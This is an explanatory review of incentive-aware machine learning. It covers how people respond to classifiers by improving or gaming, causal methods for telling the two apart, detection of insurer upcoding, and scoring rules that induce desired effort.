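# Incentive-aware machine learning: how classifiers change the qualifications of the people they judge

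## What happens when people respond to a classifier?

A classifier is a rule that uses data about a case to sort it into one of two classes. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and employers and universities use them to screen applicants. An institution usually builds one by finding a pattern that links data to known outcomes in past cases, then applies that pattern to new cases. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. But people who want a loan or a university place have a reason to change their data. Someone who knows that lenders look at credit card balances can pay one down the week before applying. Incentive-aware machine learning is the study of classifiers that judge people who respond in this way.

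The learner is the institution that trains and applies the rule, and an agent is a person who is judged by the rule and can respond to it. Features are what the learner observes about an agent, such as test scores or credit history. The label is the agent's true status, qualified (positive) or not (negative), and the decision is the classifier's output, accept or reject. The decision can differ from the label, as when a bank turns down someone who would have repaid. An agent's response can change either one. If a rule requires coursework, more people may complete it, so the choice of rule affects how many people deserve acceptance as well as who gets it.

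Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, describe a school that admits students by a cutoff on a standardised test. Once the school publishes the cutoff, students just below it try to raise their scores. Their response is called improvement if studying makes them better students, which raises the probability of a positive label. It is called manipulation, or gaming, if they gain points without becoming better prepared, so that the features change but the label doesn't. The learner sees the same higher score in both cases. Podimata's March 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, describes a common way to separate the two by dividing features into causal ones, whose change alters the label, and proxies, which only correlate with it.

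The worry is older than machine learning. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law, in short, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made much the same point about social indicators. School tests were one of his examples, since scores are a fair guide to achievement under ordinary teaching but a poor one once teachers teach for the scores. Both laws predict that measures will decay, but they offer little help to a learner who expects this and has to set a rule anyway. They also don't cover the case where chasing the measure makes people better at the thing it measures.

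### The order of play

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned the problem into a game. Their opening example starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books do well at school. An admissions classifier trained on past students would make use of that pattern, and parents who heard about it could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The game runs as follows:

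1. The learner, who knows what it costs agents to change their features, publishes a rule and commits to it.
2. Each agent sees the rule and chooses which features to present.
3. The learner applies the rule to those features.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits before the other moves. The learner cannot revise the rule after seeing how people respond, so it has to predict their responses when choosing it.

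Write *f(z)* = 1 if the rule accepts features *z* and 0 if it rejects them, *β* for the benefit of acceptance, and *c(x, z)* for the cost of moving from features *x* to features *z*. An agent who starts at *x* picks the *z* that maximises

*β f(z) − c(x, z)*.

This choice is the agent's best response, and it is easy to describe. Agents whom the rule already accepts stay where they are. An agent facing rejection looks for the cheapest features that the rule would accept and moves there if the price is below *β*. Everyone else stays put too, because a partial move costs something and earns nothing. With a threshold rule, the agents who move therefore bunch exactly at the threshold. (Hardt and colleagues code the decisions as −1 and +1, which makes acceptance worth 2. Many later papers use 0 and 1, and acceptance is worth 1.)

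The learner wants decisions that match labels, but an agent who has moved may have had one label before and another after. Hardt and colleagues apply the rule to the new features and check the decision against the old label, so in their game every response counts as manipulation. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, set a second measure beside that one. If *x′* is the agent's best response, and *y(x)* is the label of someone with features *x*, then

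strategic error = P[*f(x′)* ≠ *y(x)*],

improvement error = P[*f(x′)* ≠ *y(x′)*].

For the second measure, they redraw the label from the outcome law, the probability of a positive label given the features, and assume this law still holds after people change their features. Someone who raises their score to 0.7 is then exactly as likely to be qualified as someone who started there. This assumption is reasonable for coursework, but in the example of the attic full of books it would mean that buying books makes children better students.

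The game also assumes that agents know the rule exactly, and that the learner knows everyone's costs and benefits, lacking only the features each agent started with. Podimata calls the first assumption useful for working out what is possible in the worst case, but far from the truth.

### What a response costs

The cost function matters a great deal in these models because it determines which features each person can reach. Podimata finds two main families of cost function in the literature. In the first, cost is proportional to the distance between the old and new features. The learner measures that distance either as the sum of the sizes of the changes in each feature or as the straight-line distance between the two points, then multiplies it by a constant. Raising a feature therefore costs as much as lowering it by the same amount.

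Hardt and colleagues introduced the other family, separable costs. In its simplest form, a function *g* assigns a cost to every set of features, and moving from *x* to *z* costs the difference if it is positive and nothing otherwise: *c(x, z)* = max{0, *g(z)* − *g(x)*}. A household that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books, and getting rid of books is free. In the special case of linear costs, each feature has a cost per unit and the agent bears the net total. Oddly, this lets a drop in one feature offset the cost of a rise in another. Shrivastava and colleagues avoid this by counting the cost of every rise separately and giving no credit for falls.

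*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) contains a sharper objection to separable costs. They imply that, for any two sets of features, moving from one to the other costs nothing in at least one direction. This is hard to believe of real credentials, since it would mean that a lawyer could gain a nurse's qualifications at no cost, or a nurse could gain a lawyer's.

The assumption gives the learner a problem that a computer can solve. If two agents have features with the same price tag, every destination costs them the same, so any rule the learner publishes accepts both or neither. The learner therefore loses nothing by considering only thresholds on the price tag, and can find the best threshold from labelled examples with a one-dimensional search. Hardt and colleagues prove that the resulting rule comes arbitrarily close to the best accuracy achievable against responding agents,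 even for labels that are computationally hard to learn in the ordinary setting. The best achievable accuracy may still be low if what is costly to acquire has little to do with being qualified. For general costs, finding a rule that is close to the best is NP-hard, even when the cost is a proper distance and the learner knows every label, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

In 2015 Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function roughly reflected the revenue a spammer loses by altering a message. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when only a little gaming occurred and the cost function was partly wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues have since run simulations in which people's responses can change their labels. In these simulations, a later classifier trained to anticipate gaming made fewer errors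 than an ordinary one on four of five datasets, but many more on the fifth, a set of law school records.

### One threshold, two readings

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and people with 0.6 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score costs 5 per unit, so nobody will raise their score by more than 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. If the learner sets the threshold at 0.6, everyone who starts above 0.4 gets in. For instance, a person at 0.5 raises their score by 0.1, at a cost of 0.5, to gain acceptance worth 1.

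In the cosmetic case, the people who started between 0.4 and 0.6 are as unqualified as before, but the learner has accepted all of them. The learner can correct this by moving the threshold to 0.8. Someone at 0.59 would then need another 0.21, at a cost of 1.05, which is more than the benefit, so they give up. Someone at 0.61 needs 0.19, at a cost of 0.95, and gets in. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, under their costs, raising the threshold of any linear rule by the benefit divided by the unit cost makes it accept exactly the people the original rule would have accepted had nobody responded. (With several features, the shift depends on whichever one raises the score most per unit of cost.) However, qualified people like the one at 0.61 now incur a cost of 0.95 to show that they are qualified. Researchers call the expected cost to qualified people the social burden.

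Now suppose that the change is real. A person who climbs from 0.5 to 0.6 has become qualified, and the move to 0.8 shuts that person out. The climb to 0.8 would cost 1.5, so the person stays at 0.5, unqualified, and the learner rejects someone whom a lower threshold would have turned into a good candidate. If starting scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Threshold | Share accepted | Wrongly accepted, if the change is cosmetic | Qualified afterwards, if the change is real |
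|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0% | 40% |

The total cost is the same in every row, because a fifth of the population moves at an average cost of 0.5 each. At 0.8, everyone who moves was already qualified, while at 0.6, everyone who moves becomes qualified if the change is real.

Accuracy alone will not lead the learner to the better row, because when the change is real, all three thresholds make no errors. No one unqualified gets in, and everyone who is qualified can. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) builds on this fact, which lets a learner who only roughly knows the true cutoff still reach zero error by setting the threshold a little high. The paper notes that its measure does not count as errors the people who could have met the true standard but cannot reach the published one. The learner in the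 table could pick 0.8, report perfect accuracy, and leave unqualified a fifth of the population who could have become qualified.

If qualification is instead a matter of probability, and someone who scores 0.6 has even odds of being qualified, a threshold of 0.6 draws people up to a score at which half of them are still unqualified. A higher threshold draws those who can reach it to a score with better odds. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the corrected threshold, here 0.8, never has a higher improvement error than the original 0.6. They place the most accurate threshold between the two, although it can be above 0.8 in a lopsided population. If nearly everyone started at 0.79, for example, a threshold of 0.95 would draw them higher still and make fewer errors than 0.8. A learner who cares only about accuracy therefore has reason to err on the strict side, even when people's efforts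 are genuine.

### Changing the features or changing the label

In the models discussed so far, agents change their features, and their label may or may not change as a result. In a second tradition, which goes back to a 1993 labour market model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, people first decide whether to become qualified, and their features follow from that decision. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019) take this approach in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*. The cost of becoming qualified varies from person to person, and once each person has decided, the model draws their features at random from those typical of qualified or unqualified people in their group. For example, a candidate might learn to program and then obtain a CV and letters of recommendation that reflect the skill imperfectly.

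Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, call this the reverse causal setting. They contrast it with spam, where senders reword their messages but the messages remain spam. In the reverse causal setting, the only way to get better features is to become qualified, so pure manipulation is impossible.

The incentives also differ, because an agent who moves a score to a published threshold knows what the decision will be, while an agent who invests in a skill only improves the chance of being accepted. People invest only if becoming qualified raises that chance enough to justify the investment, so a rule that accepts everybody or rejects everybody gives them no reason to invest. Their incentive depends on how well the rule distinguishes qualified people from unqualified ones, whereas in the threshold example,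 leniency helped people qualify as long as they still had to improve to be accepted.

Each picture fits only some cases. Paying down a card balance changes a person's features, while spending three years on a degree looks more like an investment in the label. A student who studies hard and also takes a course in test tricks is doing both.

### Error rates and fairness between groups

Two rates describe how well a rule separates people. The true positive rate is the share of qualified agents whom the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified agents whom it accepts. The qualification rate is the share of a group whose label is positive. Researchers who ask whether a rule treats groups fairly, for example men and women, mostly compare quantities of this kind. With *D* for the decision, *Y* for the label and *A* for the group, *On the Societal Impact of Machine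 Learning* (2025) gives the standard criteria as equations between groups:

- Equal acceptance rates, or statistical parity: P(*D* = 1 | *A*) is the same for every group.
- Equal error rates, or equalized odds: P(*D* = 1 | *Y*, *A*) is the same for every group, both among the qualified and among the unqualified. The weaker requirement of equal true positive rates alone goes by the name equality of opportunity.
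- Equal predictive value, or predictive parity: P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *A*) is the same for every group, so that acceptance is equally good evidence of qualification whoever receives it. Sufficiency demands the same among the rejected too.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, and a rule has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both. The rule accepts 56% of the first group and 38% of the second. About 86% of those accepted from the first group are qualified, compared with 63% from the second. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), equalized odds and sufficiency cannot both hold when qualification rates differ, except in highly restrictive cases.

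The calculation takes the 60% and the 30% as given, but when people can improve, those rates depend partly on the rule. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.6 and real change, suppose a second group has the same starting scores but a cost of 10 per unit instead of 5, perhaps because its members have to work while they study. They can raise their scores by only 0.1. The rule makes no mistakes in either group, so error rates and predictive value are equal, but 60% of the first group end up qualified and 50% of the second.

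## How can a learner tell manipulation from genuine change?

In the earlier example, whether 0.6 was a good threshold depended on whether people's changes were real, which the scores alone couldn't show. The usual answer relies on the distinction Podimata describes between causal and proxy features. A response is improvement if it changes a cause of the label, but finding out which features are causes is much harder than stating this rule.

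### A causal graph for a loan

A causal graph joins variables with arrows that run from causes to effects. Take a bank that looks at two features, an applicant's debt and the number of credit cards they hold but don't use. The label is whether the applicant would repay. A plausible graph has these arrows:

- Debt → repayment, because someone with smaller monthly payments has more money left for the new loan.
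- Careful habits → debt, unused cards and repayment. The bank cannot observe habits.
- Debt → decision and unused cards → decision, because the bank's rule uses both.

No arrow runs from unused cards to repayment, because opening a card to please the bank doesn't make a person more careful. The cards still predict repayment in past data, since careful people tend to have more unused credit and to repay. A learner can find the effect of a deliberate change, which statisticians call an intervention, by setting the variable to its new value, ignoring the arrows into it, and following the arrows out of it. Paying off debt affects both the decision and repayment, while opening a card affects only the decision.

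The causal graph can also represent lies. Income is a cause of repayment, but a forged payslip changes only reported income, which is a separate variable with no arrow to repayment.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made the distinction precise. They define the improvement that a rule *f* brings about as

*I(f)* = E[label after people respond to *f*] − E[label before].

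A rule counts as encouraging improvement if *I(f)* is positive, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. The first term is a counterfactual, the label that people with these original features would have had if they had changed them.

By this definition, even a rule that uses only a proxy can encourage improvement. Suppose practice makes people skilled, skilled people produce good portfolios, and an employer looks only at portfolios. Candidates will practise if practising and building a portfolio together take less effort than faking one. So the learner has to know how much effort each response takes, as well as what causes what.

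### Why past data cannot settle the matter

Miller and colleagues describe a software company that notices that good engineers contribute more to open-source projects. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may like to contribute. Both explanations can produce the same data. Rewarding contributions makes engineers better if the first explanation is true, but only gets them to contribute more if the second is.

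They build this into a general argument. Suppose someone has a procedure that takes past data and the cost of every change, and either returns a rule that encourages improvement or correctly reports that no such rule exists. Given a map of which variables have a direct link, anyone could use the procedure to find the direction of every arrow:

1. Pick two linked variables, *A* and *B*. Treat *B* as the label and the other variables as features.
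2. Make changes to *A* free, and price every other change above any possible benefit, so that people will change *A* or nothing.
3. Ask the procedure for a rule that improves *B*.
4. If *A* causes *B*, a suitable rule exists. It accepts people only if they set *A* to a value that raises *B*, and since this is free, everyone does. The procedure must therefore return a rule. (The proof adds a copy of *A* that people can't afford to alter, so that the rule can base each person's target on where they started.)
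5. If *B* causes *A*, changing *A* does nothing to *B*, and the procedure must report failure.
6. Repeat for every link.

Past data alone generally cannot fix the direction of the arrows, so no procedure can solve the incentive problem from past data alone.

The proof assumes that the graph has no loops or hidden common causes, and that people respond at least approximately in their own interest. It also assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. Miller and colleagues show that this last condition holds in a broad family of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. Ruling out hidden causes makes the learner's task easier, so this assumption doesn't weaken the conclusion that the task is as hard as causal inference.

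The theorem's more important limit is that it concerns a procedure that works for any label and any set of costs. A school that already knows that studying helps doesn't need such a general procedure. The argument shows that a learner needs some source of causal knowledge, and Miller and colleagues write that their results are "not hardness results per se". Experiments can reveal which way causation runs, and a learner that publishes a rule and observes what happens is already running something close to an experiment.

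### Learning from the responses

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a university that finds that school grades and the make of car parents drive to the visit day both predict students' success. If the admissions formula gives weight to cars, families will rent expensive ones. The next intake then includes students who came in expensive cars but get ordinary results, so the correlation between cars and success weakens, and a formula fitted to the new data gives cars less weight. If the formula rewards grades, students work harder and do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

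Their model predicts a numerical outcome. In its simplest version, two features have equal values before anyone responds, and only the first affects the outcome. A formula that gives each feature a weight of one half fits the old data as well as the true formula does. But suppose the university publishes the half-and-half formula and applicants respond by raising the second feature by 2. The published formula predicts that the outcome will rise by 1, but the outcome doesn't change, so only the true formula fits the old and new data together.

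This teaches the learner only about features that people actually change, and the process can get stuck. Bechavod and colleagues give a case where the second feature is worth twice as much as the first, but the initial formula gives more weight to the first, so everyone invests in that one. Many formulas then fit the data equally well, and the learner follows common practice and picks the one with the smallest weights. That formula gives the second feature no weight, so nobody ever invests in it. Bechavod and colleagues instead break ties by choosing a formula with a large weight on a feature people haven't yet changed. They prove that people then change every feature in turn and that the estimates approach the true formula as data accumulate. But some applicants will spend money on worthless features so that the learner can find out which ones matter.

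The result depends on the changes being real. If applicants cheat on an exam, their scores rise but their mastery doesn't, so the learner finds out nothing about whether mastery matters. The learner must also observe every cause that is correlated with the features it uses. Otherwise, ordinary regression has omitted-variable bias, which means it attributes the effects of a missing cause to visible features that are correlated with it.

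Suppose careful drivers cost a car insurer $400 a year less than others. The insurer can't observe care, but it can see who drives a minivan, and 80% of minivan drivers are careful compared with 30% of everyone else. A regression on past claims will show that minivan drivers cost $200 less, so the insurer offers a $200 discount. Now suppose that for every 100 existing minivan drivers, another 100 people switch to minivans for the discount without driving any better, and 30 of them are careful. The careful share among minivan drivers falls to 55%, and the true difference in cost falls to $100, half the discount.

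### Three objectives for one insurer

Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, allow for hidden causes and for actions that change several things at once. They separate three objectives a learner might have: improving outcomes after people respond, predicting those outcomes accurately, and correctly estimating how much each visible feature affects them.

Their insurance example shows how much these can differ. The insurer sees whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accident costs, by one unit each. Customers can buy a car, which makes them drive more carefully to protect it. They can also learn to ride a motorcycle, which teaches them something about the road but gives them a taste for thrills.

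| Feature the insurer rewards | Response | Effect on safety per unit of effort | Objective it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Buy a car and drive more defensively | +2 | Better outcomes |
| Driving a minivan | Neither action changes this | 0 | Accurate prediction |
| Motorcycle licence | Learn to ride and drive more recklessly | 1 − 2 = −1 | Correct parameters |

Rewarding people for having a licence causes more accidents, even though the licence is the only visible feature that reduces them, while rewarding car ownership, a proxy, makes people safer. Designing a learner to improve outcomes therefore requires knowing what people do to obtain each feature, which a correct list of causal features doesn't show.

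Shavit and colleagues' method measures this directly. With *d* visible features, the learner tries *d* + 1 rules. The baseline rule rewards nothing, and each of the others rewards a single feature. The change in average outcomes from the baseline gives that feature's weight. In the example the changes are +2, 0 and −1, so the best rule of a given overall size rewards car ownership and charges licence holders more. The learner doesn't need to know which actions are available or how many hidden features exist, and it can test the rules at the same time on different groups.

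The other objectives are harder. Prediction error combines the error on people as they were with the error in forecasting the effects of their responses. The learner has to balance the two, and Shavit and colleagues can do this efficiently only when a rule fitted to the old data overestimates the benefit of people's responses. Their method for finding the true parameters requires every feature to be visible. All three methods also need a stream of new people and make worse predictions while the learner is experimenting. They suit short-term credit better than careers, where the learner would wait decades for the outcome.

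*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) estimates the causal parameters differently, by treating the published rule as an instrument. This assumes that the rule shifts the features and affects the outcome only through them. The assumption fails in Shavit and colleagues' model, where a rule can also affect the outcome by changing hidden features, as when a new car makes its owner more careful.

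### Should the rule drop its proxies?

A learner might try to prevent manipulation by leaving out the proxies that encourage it. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, show what a learner gains and loses by doing this when its only objective is accuracy. They distinguish two ways that people's responses to the classifier change its data.

When a rule uses only proxies, people change their features but keep their old labels, so both the mix of features and the probability of each outcome given those features change. When a rule uses only causal features, and the hidden causes are independent of them, only the mix of features changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It can be the harder problem, because people may move to feature values for which the learner has little or no past data. With proxies, a learner that knows how people respond can work out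 the new relationship between features and outcomes from the old data.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method uses both kinds of feature and retrains as responses come in. In 2023 they tested it with simulated responses on card fraud data, where it reached 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for a method that treated every response as gaming and 67% for one that ignored responses. On spam data, they altered one causal feature so that increasing it helped only up to a point. The method that assumed gaming pushed 7% of cases past that point, turning them from positive to negative, and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 93% for theirs. When they deliberately put features in the wrong category, accuracy fell slowly, but it fell much faster when they discarded the same features instead. This suggests that it is usually better to keep a feature whose category is uncertain. On the fraud data, however, the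 people judged had a lower net benefit than under the ordinary classifier, even though more of them improved.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, have since identified conditions under which dropping proxies is best. In their running example, income is a cause of repayment and education is a proxy for family background. As a numerical illustration, suppose applicants from well-off families repay if they earn at least $30,000 and others need $40,000. The bank ignores education and sets its threshold at $40,000, so everyone who reaches it will repay. If everyone earning between the two figures is able and willing to raise their income to $40,000, the bank also rejects nobody who would have repaid, and so makes no errors. This remains true if people later become willing to put in more effort. A rule that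 gives credit for education would let some of them put that effort into a degree instead.

A rule that ignores education loses useful information when applicants cannot manage a raise as large as $10,000, or when background affects repayment at every income. Góis and colleagues prove that this rule's loss still stays within a fixed limit however people respond, while a rule trained on old data with proxies has no such limit. In their simulations, the best rule put less weight on the proxy as people became willing to do more to be accepted, and eventually put none. So the case for dropping proxies is strongest where the stakes are high and people can make large changes. Applicants can also gain from dropping proxies if wrongful acceptance hurts them enough later, for example through a default.

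The same issue arises when a learner gives advice. Recourse is an action by which a rejected agent can obtain a positive decision, and lenders may recommend one. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that advice which ignores causes can amount to a recommendation to open dummy credit accounts. Once enough people follow it, the lender's predictions get worse, it retrains, and the advice stops working. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable rule if responses are weak enough, and in tests on real and semi-synthetic credit data, taking causal effects into account reduced the incentive to manipulate. Their method takes the causal graph as given, which is the very thing that Miller and colleagues showed to be hard to obtain. (A learner can also estimate the outcome law without sorting its features, as Shrivastava and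 colleagues do, though they leave causal models that separate improvement from gaming to future work.)

People who respond to a classifier need causal knowledge too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers agents who are unsure of the rule, of the strength of the links between features, or of both. Finding their best response is computationally difficult when they are unsure of both, but tractable when they know either one.

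### Finding out who is gaming

Knowing where to look for manipulation may still help a learner that can't prevent it. In the United States, the government pays private health insurers more for sicker patients, so insurers have a reason to report extra diagnoses, a practice called upcoding. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) treat the insurers as agents and try to rank them by their willingness to upcode.

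A high diagnosis rate alone is a poor guide to manipulation. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an insurer reluctant to game serves a population where 12% truly have a condition and reports about 14%. A more aggressive insurer serves a healthier population, where 5% have it, and reports 10%. The second insurer inflates its rate much more but looks better because its reported rate is lower. The learner doesn't know the true rates, so it can't calculate how averse each insurer is to gaming. Chang and colleagues prove that it can still rank them by that aversion if it can estimate what each would have reported for the other's patients. For the 12% population, the aggressive insurer would have reported 17%, compared with the reluctant insurer's 14%. The method therefore compares insurers on patients with similar recorded characteristics, as a medical study might compare two treatments.

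The ranking relies on the strong assumptions that the records capture every relevant difference between patients, that all insurers face the same basic costs and rewards, and that any remaining difference in reporting is due to gaming.

On synthetic data with 20 agents whose populations differed greatly, audits of the seven agents ranked highest by one causal method caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. A standard method for spotting outliers caught 52%. The causal method lost its advantage when the populations were alike. Chang and colleagues then applied it to 37,893 Medicare patients, using 2018 records and diabetes diagnoses from 2019. They had no claims data from private insurers, so they compared states, reasoning that healthcare providers also gain from extra diagnoses. States that ranked high for gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, but the strongest of these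 correlations was only 0.29 (p = 0.036). They checked 104 state statistics, and chance alone would produce about four correlations that strong. The Medicare results therefore justify further investigation, but they are hardly evidence that gaming is more common in any particular state.

*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many reports are false by using effects that a real illness has and an invented one lacks, such as higher medical costs. Suppose diabetes adds $5,000 to a patient's annual costs in data from a programme where nobody has a reason to lie. Among one insurer's otherwise similar patients, those with a reported diagnosis cost only $4,000 more than the rest. If the insurer reports every true case, then (5,000 − 4,000) ÷ 5,000 = 20% of its reported diagnoses are false.

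Their method outperformed the alternatives on semi-synthetic and real Medicare data, but it assumes that the illness has the same effect in both datasets. An insurer that manages diabetes unusually well, and so spends less on each diabetic patient, could look like one that invents cases.

### Hard cases

A test preparation course may teach a student some mathematics and some tricks for multiple-choice questions. Both raise the student's score, but only the mathematics will help at university. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that it can be meaningless to ask whether a feature like this score is causal or a proxy, because people usually can't set an observable feature directly, and the same feature can change through genuine improvement or manipulation.

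The objection is a good one against sorting features, but it is weaker if the learner sorts actions instead. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) lets agents choose between manipulation and improvement, and finds that a firm which anticipates the choice sets stricter thresholds that push people towards improvement. But a preparation course combines the two, and students can't get one without the other. Shavit and colleagues' model can handle this because it allows one action to change several things. If a course adds 10 points to a student's score but only 2 points' worth of mathematics, the learner should expect 2 points of improvement and treat the other 8 as noise that it has rewarded.

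A feature can also affect people differently. Suppose a bank rewards applicants who take a second job. Half of them earn more and become better at repaying. The other half have children, spend the extra money on childcare, fall behind on other bills and become worse at repaying. The average effect is zero, so the bank's rule encourages gaming under Miller and colleagues' definition, although nobody has manipulated anything. They give a mathematical example in which a real effect also averages to zero, and the key assumption of their theorem fails in that case.

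They also define improvement for people with a particular set of features, which helps if the bank can see who has children. If it can't, the kind of experiment Shavit and colleagues propose would show no change in average repayment, and the bank would conclude that second jobs don't affect repayment.

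## Which scoring rules lead people to put effort where the evaluator wants it?

A teacher may know that studying makes students better and that copying answers doesn't, but be unable to reward studying directly. The teacher sees only a test score and a homework score, and students can raise both by studying or by copying. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, take this causal knowledge as given and ask when a learner (they call it the evaluator) that sees only features can still get people to put effort into the actions it wants.

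They reject two simpler remedies. Keeping the rule secret tends not to work for long, because people can infer the rule from its decisions, and until they do, secrecy favours insiders. A rule whose results nobody could influence would end gaming, but it would also give nobody a reason to study.

### From effort to a score

In their model, an agent has a fixed budget of effort, say one hour, to divide among several actions. Write *x<sub>j</sub>* for the effort spent on action *j*, and *α<sub>ji</sub>* for the weight that links action *j* to feature *i*. The feature then takes the value

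*F<sub>i</sub>* = *f<sub>i</sub>*(Σ<sub>j</sub> *α<sub>ji</sub> x<sub>j</sub>*),

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is an increasing function that may flatten out, so that extra effort can bring diminishing returns. The learner publishes a rule that turns features into a score, and the agent divides the hour in whatever way gives the highest score.

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider only monotone rules, under which increasing a feature never lowers the score and there is always some feature whose increase would raise it. The simplest are linear rules, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight of zero or more and add up the results.

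In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test, or look up homework answers online. Suppose returns are linear. An hour of studying adds 1 point to both scores, while an hour spent on either shortcut adds 1.5 points to one score and nothing to the other. A student who cared about only one of the scores would always take the shortcut, but the overall grade depends on how the teacher weights them:

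| Weight on test and homework | An hour of studying | An hour of cheating on the test | An hour of copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Studying counts towards both scores, so it is the best choice as long as neither weight is above two-thirds. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a restaurant review site could use this effect. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food brings in both good reviews and customers. A ranking that balances reviews and visits therefore favours better food.

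Balancing the test and the homework stops working if the shortcuts are too effective. If each shortcut adds 3 points an hour, a student who spends half an hour on each gets 1.5 on both the test and the homework, compared with 1 on both from an hour of studying, so no monotone rule can make studying the best choice. Punishing suspiciously high scores wouldn't help either, because 20 minutes on each shortcut gives the same scores as an hour of studying and leaves the student 20 minutes to spare.

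### The substitution test

The general test likewise compares one hour of the action the evaluator wants with the fastest mixture of actions that does at least as well on every feature. This mixture takes *κ* hours, where *κ* can't be more than 1 because the mixture could be one hour of the action itself.

If *κ* is below 1, the agent can switch to the substitute, lose nothing on any feature, and use the time left over to raise the score further, so the agent will never choose the desired action under any monotone rule. In the classroom, if an hour of cheating adds *a* to the test score and an hour of copying adds *b* to the homework score, matching the effect of an hour of studying takes 1/*a* + 1/*b* hours of shortcuts. If both add 1.5, this takes 80 minutes, and the student gains nothing by switching. If both add 2, the shortcuts take the same time as studying, and if both add 3, they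 take only 40 minutes.

The harder half of the theorem is that a suitable linear rule always exists when *κ* equals 1. Finding *κ* is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual problem is to choose a weight for each feature so that an hour of the desired action adds as much as possible to the score, while an hour of any action adds at most 1. If *κ* is 1, there are weights at which the desired action adds exactly 1 an hour and no other action adds more, so the learner can use those weights. In the classroom with shortcuts worth 1.5, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 work. Diminishing returns change which weights the learner needs, but not whether suitable weights exist.

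Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this to mixtures of actions. They prove that if any monotone rule induces a given division of effort, then some linear rule does too, and an efficient algorithm can find it. Whether a mixture can be induced depends only on which actions it includes, not on how much effort goes into each. A rule counts as inducing a division if that division is one of the agent's best responses, even if there are others. When returns are linear, an agent splits effort between two actions only if both raise the score equally per unit of effort, so the learner relies on the agent to choose the desired split.

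By the same test, an extra feature can only help the learner, because a substitute then has to match one more number. If the teacher adds an oral exam for which studying is the only useful preparation, the teacher can induce studying even when the shortcuts add 3. An action the learner has overlooked has the opposite effect, because it gives the agent more possible substitutes. So a teacher who doesn't know all the ways to cheat will, if anything, be too optimistic about being able to induce studying.

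### When the learner wants more than one thing

Suppose a teacher wants students both to read and to write. An hour of reading adds 3 to a reading mark, an hour of writing adds 3 to a writing mark, and an hour of memorising model answers adds 2 to both. The teacher can get students to read by counting only the reading mark, or to write by counting only the writing mark. But a student who spends half an hour on each gets 1.5 on both marks, and could get the same marks from 45 minutes of memorising, so no monotone rule will get the student to do both.

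When there are many actions, some pairs may conflict in this way while others don't. Finding the largest set of desirable actions that a rule can induce together is then NP-hard, because it is as hard as finding the largest group of party guests in which no two are enemies. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the learner can still optimise efficiently over desirable effort if the objective has diminishing returns and either one rule can induce all the desirable actions together or there are only a few of them.

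A learner often also wants its rule to fit past data. Finding the most accurate linear rule among those that induce desirable effort is NP-hard in general, but tractable if only one action is desirable. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* has a similar result for agents who want to pass a classifier rather than get the highest possible score. Finding a good classifier becomes a convex problem, which computers solve well, when the learner wants to encourage changes in just one feature. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem doesn't cover agents who just want to pass. A pass mark isn't monotone in their sense, since a higher score doesn't benefit someone who has already passed, and they leave open which rules work best for accept-or-reject decisions.

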